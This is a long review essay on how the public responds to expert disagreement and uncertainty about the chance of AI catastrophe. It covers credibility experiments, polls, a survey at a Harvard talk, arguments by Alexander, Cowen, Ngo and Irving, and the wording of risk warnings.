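*Conflictive Uncertainty* (Zhu, Shou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured the effect of disagreement on 100 British and American adults. Participants read two bloggers' estimates of the chance of something good, such as winning $100 or a medicine working. Some read that both bloggers put the chance at 30% to 70%, and others read that one said 30% and the other 70%. Participants rated the bloggers' credibility at an average of 41 out of 100 when the bloggers agreed on the range and 24 when they disagreed. They considered the agreed range as good as a known chance of 45%, and the disagreement only as good as 38%.

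Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a rule of thumb that only one answer can be true, so at least one of two contradictory sources must be wrong. Not everyone applies this rule. In their second experiment, 36% of the 195 participants rated the conflicting sources as at least as credible as the agreeing ones. These participants also tended to be more trusting in general.

Credentials make sources more credible, but sources who have them still lose credibility when they disagree. In the second experiment, sources described as doctors scored 62 when they agreed on a range and 51 when they disagreed. Sources without a stated occupation scored 49 and 38, the same 11-point drop. In a third experiment, people who had read two bloggers who disagreed learned afterwards that both were doctors, and the bloggers' credibility rose from 39 to 55. That is about the same as the 54 given to bloggers who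 agreed on a range, but those bloggers had no credentials, so doctors who agreed would probably have scored higher.

People's expectations of a field may matter more. The table shows how many insurers in Cabantous and colleagues' experiment considered both modelling firms competent.

| Hazard | Firms agreed on 1% | Firms agreed on a range | Firms disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 100% | 79% | 60% |
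| Flood | 88% | 85% | 76% |
| Hurricane | 66% | 80% | 69% |

Disagreement clearly damaged the modelling firms' reputation only for fire, where insurers have plenty of data and expect modellers to reach the same figure. For hurricanes, 52% of insurers found something unusual about two firms agreeing on exactly 1%, and 46% did when the firms disagreed. With fewer than 30 insurers in each group, that difference could be due to chance, though it is consistent with hurricane models often giving different results.

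Fire was also the hazard for which insurers charged less when the firms disagreed. The insurers thought less of the firms but did not treat the danger as greater, so experts can lose credibility without people seeing the risk as higher.

There is even less data on AI catastrophe than on hurricanes, so listeners who know this might see expert disagreement as normal and distrust anyone who reports a precise consensus. But listeners who expect AI's makers to understand their product may judge disagreement as harshly as the insurers did for fire.

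Baillon et al. (2012) found that when beliefs conflict, people give extra weight to sources who express certainty. Confident experts such as Huang and Yampolskiy could therefore influence listeners more than an expert who says the chance is hard to estimate.

### A report that gives both ends

A news report could give both figures that Rosenberg and colleagues' groups started from, 25% for the worried and 0.1% for the sceptics. None of these experiments tested such a report, but their results suggest some predictions. The table shows what a listener would conclude under different ways of combining the figures. The weights for the second and third rows come from the mean answers of shoppers who read the wide pair without dates.

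| How the listener combines 0.1% and 25% | Predicted estimate |
|---|---|
| Gives both equal weight | About 13% |
| Weights them as the shoppers did, with 25% last | About 16% |
| Weights them as the shoppers did, with 25% first | About 12% |
| Takes the geometric mean | About 1.6% |
| Believes only one group | 0.1% or 25% |

If listeners behave like the shoppers, their average estimate after hearing the report will be 12% to 16%, depending on which group it mentions last. This would greatly alarm someone who had heard only from sceptics, and slightly reassure someone who had accepted 25%.

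The prediction could easily be wrong, because the shoppers' two figures never differed by much more than a factor of two. With a fourfold difference, as in the insurance experiment, the geometric mean is 1% and the ordinary average is 1.25%, so it hardly matters which one people use. With a 250-fold difference, the ordinary average is eight times the geometric mean. People might also decide, with a gap that large, that neither group knows anything.

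The choice of experts could matter more than the order. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) contrasts the 2022 tournament's two figures for extinction alone, 3% and 0.38%. Someone who gave them equal weight would arrive at only 1.7%.

A journalist could add a middle figure, such as the median of 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The answers in that survey ranged much further above the median than below it. Judging by the results for the fatal cancer, people who read the median and both ends of the range would therefore settle on a figure above 5%.

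Conflict between experts damages their credibility more than imprecision does, so a communicator might give a single range and write that "experts put the chance between 0.1% and 25%". People would probably take this to mean something near the middle. Smithson reanalysed thousands of answers from 24 countries in which people gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of what a climate report meant by phrases such as "very likely". In 75% of cases, the best estimate was within five percentage points of the midpoint between the lowest and highest.

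Wording that suggests the experts share one wide range would mislead, because each group gave its own figure and rejected the other's. A more accurate version is "one group of forecasters put the chance at 25%, another put it at 0.1%, and neither has persuaded the other".

### Choosing a favourite expert

People may also treat disagreement as permission to believe whichever expert they prefer, and averages can hide this response. Viscusi and colleagues noticed that some shoppers considered one study more credible and ignored the other. Of the 172 people who read two undated figures about nerve disease, 25 answered with one of them. When the two figures that were far apart came with dates, about a quarter of people chose the later one.

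The shoppers had no earlier opinion about Area A, so they had little to go on except the order, the dates and their own caution. People who already have views on AI have other reasons to believe one expert over another. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work might side with LeCun, and someone who expects to lose a job to one might side with Yampolskiy. A report that gave both ends of the expert range would then push these two people further apart, and the public's average level of worry might not change.

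Zhu and colleagues consider this likely. They cite earlier research in which people gave less credibility to sources who contradicted their beliefs. Discounting a source in this way lets people take a side and avoid feeling uncertain. Zhu and colleagues' own experiments cannot confirm this, because participants rated the two sources together. A score of 24 could mean that people distrusted both bloggers, or that they trusted one and dismissed the other.

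Some evidence points the other way. Smithson's 1999 studies found no sign that identifying with one of the sources changed people's preferences or their judgements of credibility. The smokers in Viscusi and colleagues' survey could have reassured themselves by favouring the low estimate, but they tended to average the two estimates. However, the survey concerned environmental hazards, which smokers may have had no particular wish to play down.

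Climate change is a closer match for AI, because many people have firm opinions about it before they read anything new. Cameron (2005), in *Updating subjective risks in the presence of conflicting information*, found that the source and nature of the information could affect groups of people differently, both in how large they expected the risk to be and how uncertain they felt. The public's average response could therefore be a poor guide to how any one audience will respond.

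An experiment on AI could test the two explanations. Researchers would ask people for their own estimate first, show them the 25% and the 0.1% in random order, and then measure separately how much they believe each group of forecasters. If people tend to give the higher figure extra weight, those who began as sceptics should end up well above 0.1%. If people choose the expert they like, sceptics should move towards 0.1% and worried people towards 25%, whichever figure comes last.

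## What has been tested with the public about AI catastrophe

No published experiment appears to have varied how uncertain a warning about AI catastrophe sounds. Such an experiment might tell one group that the chance is 10% and give other groups a range, a report that experts disagree, or a statement that nobody knows. Researchers have run similar experiments on drinking water and COVID-19. Those who study AI warnings usually test whether they work at all and which ones work best, so their results are only indirect evidence of how people respond to a speaker who admits not knowing the probability.

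### Warnings that express no doubt

The strongest evidence that warnings about AI catastrophe affect people comes from three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its possible benefits. According to the summary in Neuroscience News, the headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more than catastrophe did.

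The summary mentions no headlines that differed in how certain they sounded, so it is unknown whether "AI could wipe out humanity, but nobody knows how likely that is" would have raised concern as much. Adding a few such headlines to the same design would answer the question.

Two other experiments told people what scientists think about the benefits of AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports that messages about scientific consensus made people believe that more scientists agreed. This belief was associated with more hope about AI and more support for research on it. Expert opinion can therefore matter to how people see AI, but their reactions to agreement about benefits are a poor guide to how they would react to disagreement about a catastrophe.

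### Arguments shown with counterarguments

A speaker can also signal doubt by presenting both sides. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey of about 570 Americans, run in four rounds. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, which is a wider category than AI catastrophe. They then read one argument that AI is dangerous, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the likelihood again.

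In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. If people who changed their minds were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. AI Impacts left out the counterarguments in two later rounds, and estimates rose overall in those rounds.

This is fairly weak evidence because it compares one small round with other rounds that had different people. A proper test would randomly assign people in the same round to see the counterarguments or not. The arguments alone also had little effect. In the main round, which had 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, a difference that could be due to chance. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

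Unlike an admission that nobody knows, counterarguments usually give reasons to think the danger is small, but some come close to such an admission. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the group's published list, includes the argument that highly capable AI systems with harmful goals will take control of the future. The first counterargument to it is that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals. A reader who lowers an estimate for that reason treats an unclear danger as a smaller one. Nobody tested that counterargument by itself, so the survey doesn't show how many people did this.

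The argument from expert opinion raised participants' estimates the least. Participants read that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. Before reading any argument, their median estimate was 11% and their average was 24%. A reader commenting on the results suggested that the 5% pulled those higher estimates down. If so, a speaker who quotes a p(doom) of 5% as a warning could reassure much of the audience, and would avoid this by leaving the number out.

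Other results give reason to doubt that small changes mean much. As a control, AI Impacts included an argument that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, and participants found it more compelling than most of the real arguments. One participant rated an argument's persuasiveness four out of five, then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

People also gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they used a slider or typed a number. The buttons included "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. Many people probably had no settled probability in mind before the survey asked for one.

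### A talk at Harvard

Most surveys ask how likely a catastrophe is without asking how sure people are of their answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) asked both questions at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

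About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They also rated their confidence in that answer from 1, "not at all confident (pure guess)", to 5, "completely confident (firm, unchangeable view)".

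| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median range for the probability | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Average probability, using the middle of each range | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| "Very" or "completely" confident | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

Most people kept the same probability range, but 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs. The shift was largest among those who knew least about the subject. Of the 15 people who had heard only "a little" about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but ten people are too few to support a conclusion about experts.

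People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, though the link was modest (a correlation of 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match). Part of the link comes from newcomers, whose probability estimates and confidence both rose most. Kestin and Soares take it as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and felt clearer about them. That is plausible, but a persuasive speaker could produce the same pattern whether or not his evidence was good, because people can feel surer without learning anything that justifies it.

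Even after the talk, the average attendee gave a probability above 50% with only middling confidence. This suggests that some people can think a catastrophe likely and still regard their estimate as uncertain. But the survey could not identify everyone who had no idea, because the probability question had no "don't know" option. Before the talk, the median attendee chose the middle range, which was labelled "roughly a coin flip". That label fits people who have no idea as well as people who think the odds are even.

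The ranges may have affected the answers in another way, because the survey offered only one below 5%. The buttons in the AI Impacts survey divided low probabilities more finely, and people who used them gave lower estimates.

The audience was also far from typical. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Although the survey was anonymous, some may have felt pressure to agree with Soares, who was both the speaker and an author of the study. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of his arguments from the effect of spending an hour thinking about the subject.

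The main limitation for a speaker who wants to say "nobody knows" is that the audience heard a confident case for danger. No second audience heard the same arguments from someone who declined to estimate the probability, so we can't tell whether admitting this uncertainty would have left people less worried, less confident or both.

Estimates rose at Harvard even though the audience heard counterarguments, whereas counterarguments may have kept estimates from rising in the first round of the AI Impacts survey. This may be because Soares could answer each objection, while the survey's participants saw objections with no reply. A reader of the survey had suggested adding replies to offset the objections' effect. But the audiences and formats differed so much that this explanation is only a guess.

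### Which messages people prefer

Some campaigners think it is a mistake to talk to the public about extinction at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. The aim was to find out which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative.

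Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method produces a ranking, so some theme has to come last even if every message works. The result is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about catastrophe raised concern, although people worried more about immediate harms. A ranking also does not measure how many people would act. Choosing a message in an online survey takes much less effort than writing to a politician, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone wrote to one.

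Three messages are a small sample of what someone could say about existential risk, and a single message can change a theme's average considerably. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the average. Without that message, the average was about zero, meaning that people picked the other two as best and worst about equally often.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI. Uncertainty could be another reason, since people know what losing a job is like, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. To test this, researchers would need to compare messages about the same catastrophe that differ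 only in how certain they sound.

### What "not sure" means

The share of people in national polls who give no opinion on AI catastrophe depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published a few weeks after the public exchange between Coxon and Hubinger, found widespread concern that AI could threaten human survival, and almost everyone gave an answer. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* asked whether any technology would end the human race, and more people gave no definite answer than in the Quinnipiac poll. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers 2023 polling on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.

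| Poll | Question | Yes | No | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race? | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Rethink Priorities | Agree with the CAIS statement? | 59% | 26% | 15% |

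The last column is the share left after "yes" and "no". For the CAIS statement, it includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed as well as those who didn't know.

Far more people in the Quinnipiac poll gave no answer when asked whether AI would do more harm than good than when asked whether they were concerned about human survival. This is probably because people can be concerned without having any view of the odds. Someone who believes nobody can know the chance of a catastrophe may sensibly answer "somewhat concerned", so the 2% who gave no answer to the survival question are a poor estimate of how many Americans think the risk is unknown.

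People who answer "not sure" may know little about AI, think nobody can know, or not care. The best evidence is for the first explanation. When Rethink Priorities asked people to explain their answers to the CAIS statement, those who had answered "don't know" or "neither" typically expressed uncertainty or ambivalence, and one wrote, "I'm not knowledgeable on the topic". Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse these comments, so the share of people giving each reason is unknown.

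People may also use a middle answer to hide a lack of knowledge. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults but did not ask about catastrophe. 36% neither agreed nor disagreed with the false statement that AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way. On a question of fact, that answer probably means "I don't know". On statements about AI's effects on society, 17% to 31% chose the middle answer, which could equally mean that they saw good arguments on both sides.

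No poll described here offered "nobody can know" as an answer, so the number of people who hold that view is unknown. Some pollsters make it harder to estimate by combining different responses when they report results. In its mid-2026 survey on AI, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put "don't know", "not sure" and refusals to answer in a single column. A follow-up question could ask people who are unsure whether they lack information themselves or think the experts lack it too. A speaker might help the first group by explaining AI, while the second may already accept that no probability is defensible.

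Ignorance can also lead people to dismiss the danger. One person who disagreed with the CAIS statement admitted not fully understanding AI, but did not see why people couldn't just shut off a dangerous system. Another rejected "catastrophic fairy tales without scientific basis". About 22% of those who disagreed wrote that AI was not yet a threat, and many seemed to think this was reason enough not to worry now.

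Indifference is easier to find among people who do give an opinion. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but more than nine in ten of them did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. Only 6% of all voters did. The title's "don't care" may be too strong, since a voter who worries about AI might still put two more immediate problems first or think that voting cannot affect it.

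Some people who expect AI to destroy humanity may not hold that opinion firmly. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). If more than half also expected AI to destroy humanity, as the headline indicates, at least one in ten held both views. The two views are compatible, because a system less intelligent than humans could still cause a catastrophe, but few people are likely to have thought of this before answering.

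## Conveying an unknown risk without implying that it is zero

Jensen Huang and some of the people who disagreed with the CAIS statement treated the lack of evidence for a catastrophe as a reason not to worry about one. A speaker who tells the public that nobody knows the risk should expect this response and choose words that make it less likely.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander named the mistake of arguing that everything will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it. Nothing in that premise favours a good outcome over a bad one, so "it will be a disaster" would follow equally well. Alexander notes that people used to assume advanced AI was decades away because they had no idea when it would arrive, and then AI progressed faster than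 most of them had expected.

Alexander put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, so he thought that people would probably survive. But he objected to drawing that conclusion from uncertainty alone.

The argument needs another premise, and Alexander tests three against an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

The case for presuming a very low chance until someone produces strong evidence, because very few things ever threaten to kill everyone, depends on the reference class. Nobody has a record of alien starships to consult. For AI, past inventions suggest a risk near 0%, while human species replaced by more intelligent ones suggest a risk near 100%. Choosing between them requires an argument about AI, which the appeal to uncertainty was supposed to make unnecessary.

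Another argument is that extinction is only one of many possible futures. If the aliens might be traders, missionaries, scientists or any of 96 other harmless things, the chance that they kill everyone seems to be 1%. Thinking up another hundred harmless possibilities would cut that figure to 0.5%. But the same method can also raise it, since listing 99 harmless outcomes and 99 ways for the aliens to kill everyone gives 50%.

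The last is a rule that a claim has no chance of being true until someone proves it. Applied fairly, the rule would also give no chance to the claim that the aliens are harmless.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had a better argument than the bare fallacy. Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, recommends "radical agnosticism", by which he means treating every specific scenario for AI as fairly unlikely. His case for going ahead has four main steps:

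1. Nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of a radical new technology. Nobody did so for fire, the printing press or fossil fuels.
2. People went ahead with those technologies anyway and were better off for it, despite terrible harm along the way. Cowen links the printing press to Europe's wars of religion and the writings of Hitler, and would still choose to have it.
3. Stopping AI would not keep the world as it is. American dominance and the long lull in radical technological change may both be ending, so people face deep uncertainty whatever they do.
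4. AI could bring immense benefits, including help with other existential risks. If America holds back, China may shape the technology instead.

Cowen does not infer safety from ignorance alone. His conclusion also depends on the past record, the lack of a safe alternative and the expected benefits. When people ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, he answers that the question assumes the passenger can stay safely at home, which he thinks nobody can do.

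He also warns that people who think about AI for a long time tend to talk themselves into pessimism. It is much easier to describe how everything could end than how a complicated society would adapt and carry on. This is a fair reason to distrust a p(doom) reached by imagining scenarios, but the correct figure could still be high.

The second step is the weakest because the historical record contains only technologies whose disasters left survivors. Fire, for example, destroyed many towns, and the survivors learned to build and plan them differently. If a disaster had left no survivors, nobody would be around to record it. The record is therefore good evidence that societies recover from harm, but poor evidence about a harm from which they could not recover.

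The first step also supports less than Cowen's argument requires. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* points out that engineers can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down, even if nobody can predict what nuclear power will do to society. Arguments that people could lose control of an AI system are closer to the prediction about the reactor. If the long-term effects of AI are unforeseeable, that includes the good ones, yet Cowen expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably.

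Cowen's reply about the plane is stronger, because a ban would have unpredictable effects too. But governments have options between a ban and unrestricted development. Cowen supports research on aligning AI and has funded some of it, and he objects mainly to restrictions. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) argues that people who fear extinction need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. This is a dispute about which side has to justify its position, and people can take either side without offering a probability.

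Cowen's essay communicates the risk in a seriously flawed way. He says that nobody can predict the outcome, then calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility". Alexander asks whether that means 33%, 5% or 1%. Most readers will take it to mean that they can ignore the danger.

### Even odds and certain doom

Alexander makes a different mistake when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%. Someone who knows nothing about AI would then give 50% to "AI will kill everyone by 2050" and also to "AI will kill everyone by 2100". Together, those answers rule out any chance that it happens between 2050 and 2100, which is a strong claim to make from no knowledge. The same person might give 50% each to AI, nuclear war and an engineered virus as the thing that ends humanity this century, which adds up to an impossible 150%.

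Alexander mainly criticized people who present a low estimate as if it followed from ignorance. He is right that it doesn't, but neither does an estimate of 50%.

Not knowing the risk doesn't justify a high estimate either. A commenter on *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, finds it hard to predict when and how people will build human-level AI, and is more pessimistic as a result. The commenter reasons that researchers who can't predict basic facts about a system will struggle to make it safe. This is a sensible argument about the people in charge of the system, whose ignorance can add to the danger as a pilot's would and a passenger's would not. But it doesn't show how much danger their ignorance adds.

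Another commenter makes the more general point that doubting one's own reasoning moves an estimate up or down towards a fallback, meaning whatever one would have believed without that reasoning. Suppose someone's reasoning about AI leads them to a 90% chance of catastrophe, but they think there is a 40% chance that the reasoning is badly flawed. With a fallback of 1%, their overall estimate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 1%, or about 54%. With a fallback of 50%, it is 74%. If the reasoning had led to 1% instead, the same doubts and a fallback of 50% would raise the overall estimate to about 21%.

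In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that superintelligence is only a matter of time and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions, but leaves open which ones. The 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, so the argument also needs some reason to think it would be dangerous.

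One reader replied that the chance of catastrophe in any given decade should start far below 1% and rise only with evidence. Both sides start from ignorance but choose different defaults. Todd's finding that almost everyone underestimated recent AI progress counts against the reader's default, though it doesn't settle how dangerous superintelligence would be.

### Ngo's advice to speakers

Ngo thinks many arguments about AI go wrong because people report probabilities in two different ways. Some report what their own reasoning implies. Others first allow for "Knightian uncertainty", which in Ngo's usage means flaws or gaps they can't identify in their picture of the world. For example, someone might be unable to imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate, but still put the chance of cooperation at 10% or 30%, because their imagination is a poor guide to such things.

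He describes a conversation in which one person says there is a 90% chance of catastrophe. The other asks how anyone could be so sure about something unprecedented. The first says they have thought about it a lot and see hardly any way to survive. The second replies that nobody can forecast that well, and both get frustrated. They never discuss why the first person sees so few ways to survive.

Ngo's remedy is to say things that stay true however large an allowance the listener makes for the unknown. He gives three pieces of advice:

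- Describe the reasoning instead of the world. "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" is better than "we're all going to die".
- When describing the world, choose softer wording, such as "we're probably all going to die".
- When giving a number, explain that it would change with a different allowance for the unknown.

A commenter suggests that someone who believes the risk is over 90% could say "at least 10%", but doubts that this would help much, because people like Cowen and Yudkowsky disagree about how to reason about new technologies in the first place. Ngo replies that this disagreement may matter less once people discuss the details of AI.

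An estimate of "at least 10%" would remain defensible even if much of the speaker's reasoning were in doubt, but listeners may forget the "at least", which the headlines about Hubinger left out. It can also hide what the speaker thinks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton saying that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10%. It also quotes him saying in April 2024 that he thought the existential threat was above 50%. Someone who heard only the first figure would greatly underestimate how worried he was.

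A speaker who cannot defend any probability can't say "at least 10%" either, because a lower limit needs justification. But they can say, for example, "I don't know of any method that would reliably keep a system like that under control." This is a claim about what the speaker knows, and listeners can question it.

Ngo also suggests splitting a probability into "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty", much like Lohn's triplets. He admits that people, himself included, often report only the first number and count the unknown part as "false". Suppose someone's judgement is 20% catastrophe, 10% no catastrophe and 70% unknown. Reporting only the "20%" makes it sound as if there is an 80% chance of no catastrophe. This is a numerical version of the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, and even a careful speaker can commit it without noticing.

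Ngo bases his advice on his own debates with Yudkowsky, not on experiments. He expects the changes to weaken a speaker's rhetoric slightly.

### Evidence that comes too late

People who hear that nobody knows the risk may reasonably suggest waiting until somebody does. A strong recent reply comes from Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute. He argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that people probably won't settle some of the most basic debates about AI's future and safety until it is too late to change course. He puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50% and expects the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, but he says that he is "not claiming precision" and means to highlight that these debates remain unsettled.

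If he is right about the timing, waiting for an answer amounts to going ahead. A government can put off a decision about a slow-acting food additive for five years, read the new studies and still ban it, but it can't do that with a danger that becomes irreversible before the studies are finished.

Evidence about the risk will build up in time to use it if tests on existing systems are a good guide to later ones. In an interview recorded in June, Irving doubted that they are (Reed, 2026). He thinks the companies' safety plans might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will, because all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. He expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If it happens, both reassuring and alarming results from today's models will be less informative than they look.

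Irving concludes that the time to pause AI development is now. His point about timing isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a pause has drawbacks and might fail. Someone could accept the point and still prefer a less drastic measure. The International AI Safety Report calls the general problem of deciding when to act on limited evidence the "evidence dilemma". According to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, the report argues that waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, but that acting on too little carries its own risks.

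His 50% is also easy to misunderstand. He gives reasons for it, but he also offers it as a sign that the basic questions are open. TIME's summary of the essay for search engines and social media quotes the 50% but leaves out the remark about precision. "We can't expect to know until it is too late to change course" would have made his main point without a number.

### "No evidence", "cannot be ruled out" and "low confidence"

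"There is no evidence that AI will escape human control" could mean that researchers looked hard and found nothing, or that nobody has been able to look. The first should reassure a listener much more than the second. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that a danger exists, and researchers then find nothing using tests that never raise a false alarm. If the tests would have caught a real danger 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would have caught it only 5% of the time, the chance is still about 9.5%. Tests on existing systems are probably closer to the 5% case when a danger appears only in more capable ones.

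The early days of COVID-19 show how reassurance of this kind can fail. On 14 January 2020, the World Health Organization relayed the Chinese authorities' preliminary finding of "no clear evidence" that the new virus spread between people. A WHO official told reporters the same day that limited spread was possible, but people remembered the first message. Six days later, Chinese officials confirmed that the virus did spread between people.

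Alexander tells a harsher version in which doctors found no study of whether the virus could spread and told people to relax. When asked for evidence that it could not spread, they replied that they didn't need any. This is a caricature, but asking for evidence of safety is a good test. A speaker who says there is no evidence that an AI system will escape control can add a sentence saying there is also no evidence that it will stay under control, if that is true.

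Saying that a risk "cannot be ruled out" has the opposite problem, because this is true of almost everything. Some listeners will think officials are saying it to protect themselves, and others will suspect that the officials know more than they are saying. In Wiedemann and colleagues' experiments, a similar statement about mobile phones made students more afraid but did not significantly raise their rating of the risk. This is weak evidence that such phrases worry people without telling them much.

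Analysts use "low confidence" to mean that their evidence is weak, but in ordinary English it expresses doubt. So "we have low confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe" sounds like "we doubt it", while "we have low confidence that AI will stay under control" sounds like a warning, even though an analyst with weak evidence could write either sentence. In Irwin and Mandel's experiments, even professional analysts confused confidence with probability, so the public is unlikely to do better.

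Longer wordings can remove some of these ambiguities. Those in the table are suggestions, and whether readers would understand them better is untested.

| Common phrase | How it can suggest that the risk is zero | Fuller wording |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no evidence that AI will escape human control." | Researchers checked, and it won't. | "Tests on existing systems cannot show whether a more capable one would stay under control." |
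| "Loss of control cannot be ruled out." | Officials say that about everything. | "People could lose control of AI, and nobody can say how likely that is." |
| "We have low confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe." | The experts doubt it. | "The evidence is too weak to tell us whether AI will cause a catastrophe." |

### Known, unknown and being done

In *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* (2018), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sets out six principles for officials in an emergency. Under one of them, "Be Right", it suggests telling people what is known, what is not known and what officials are doing to fill the gaps. A related CDC checklist, *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication*, warns officials not to over-reassure people and offers sentences such as "I wish we knew more."

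A listener who hears only "we have found no harm so far" may conclude that there is none. This format makes that conclusion harder to draw by next listing what nobody has been able to check. Describing the work under way also suggests that these gaps matter, since people rarely investigate a danger they have dismissed.

CDC designed the format for emergencies that have already begun, such as floods, epidemics and chemical spills, when officials expect to learn more within days. Answers about AI catastrophe may take years or, if Irving is right, may come too late. CDC's guidance to keep public "outrage" in proportion to the hazard doesn't carry over at all, because officials can't follow it without knowing how large the hazard is.

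Experience from a chemical spill gives some support for saying openly that a risk is unknown. In January 2014, an industrial chemical called crude MCHM leaked into the Elk River in West Virginia and contaminated the drinking water of about 300,000 people. Health officials had few firm facts for days, and residents were angry. According to *Risk Perception*, an article on environmental health, the local health director, Rahul Gupta, later concluded that being frank about the limits of their knowledge had done the most to establish trust. This is one official's judgement, and there is no comparison with a similar town where officials spoke differently. His conclusion is also about trust, and doesn't show whether residents took "we don't know" to mean that the water was safe.

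The third part of the format can bring back the false reassurance that the second part removes, because "Researchers are working on it" may suggest that they have the problem under control. A speaker discussing AI should therefore say how far the work has got. Gowers, for example, has joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which its founder, Tsimerman, announced in September 2026. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematics, especially in the short term. A speaker who mentioned the institute but left this out would make the situation sound better than Tsimerman thinks it is.

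### Adding a reason to act

The CDC also advises officials to give people something to do, because this calms anxiety and gives them a sense of control. The checklist suggests offering people a minimum response, a maximum one and a recommended one in between. During a spill, all three might be ways to avoid tap water. Members of the public can do much less about AI, but they could read about it, write to a politician or join a campaign.

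In Wiedemann and Schütz's experiment, people who read about precautions against mobile phone radiation felt more threatened, which is almost the opposite of what CDC expects. Both may be right, because the precautions in the experiment were mostly measures taken by authorities, which may have signalled danger, while CDC has in mind things people can do for themselves. Nobody has tested this difference in a warning about AI. Mentioning a precaution that signals danger might even help keep listeners from concluding that the risk is zero, but the speaker should be able to defend the precaution on its merits.

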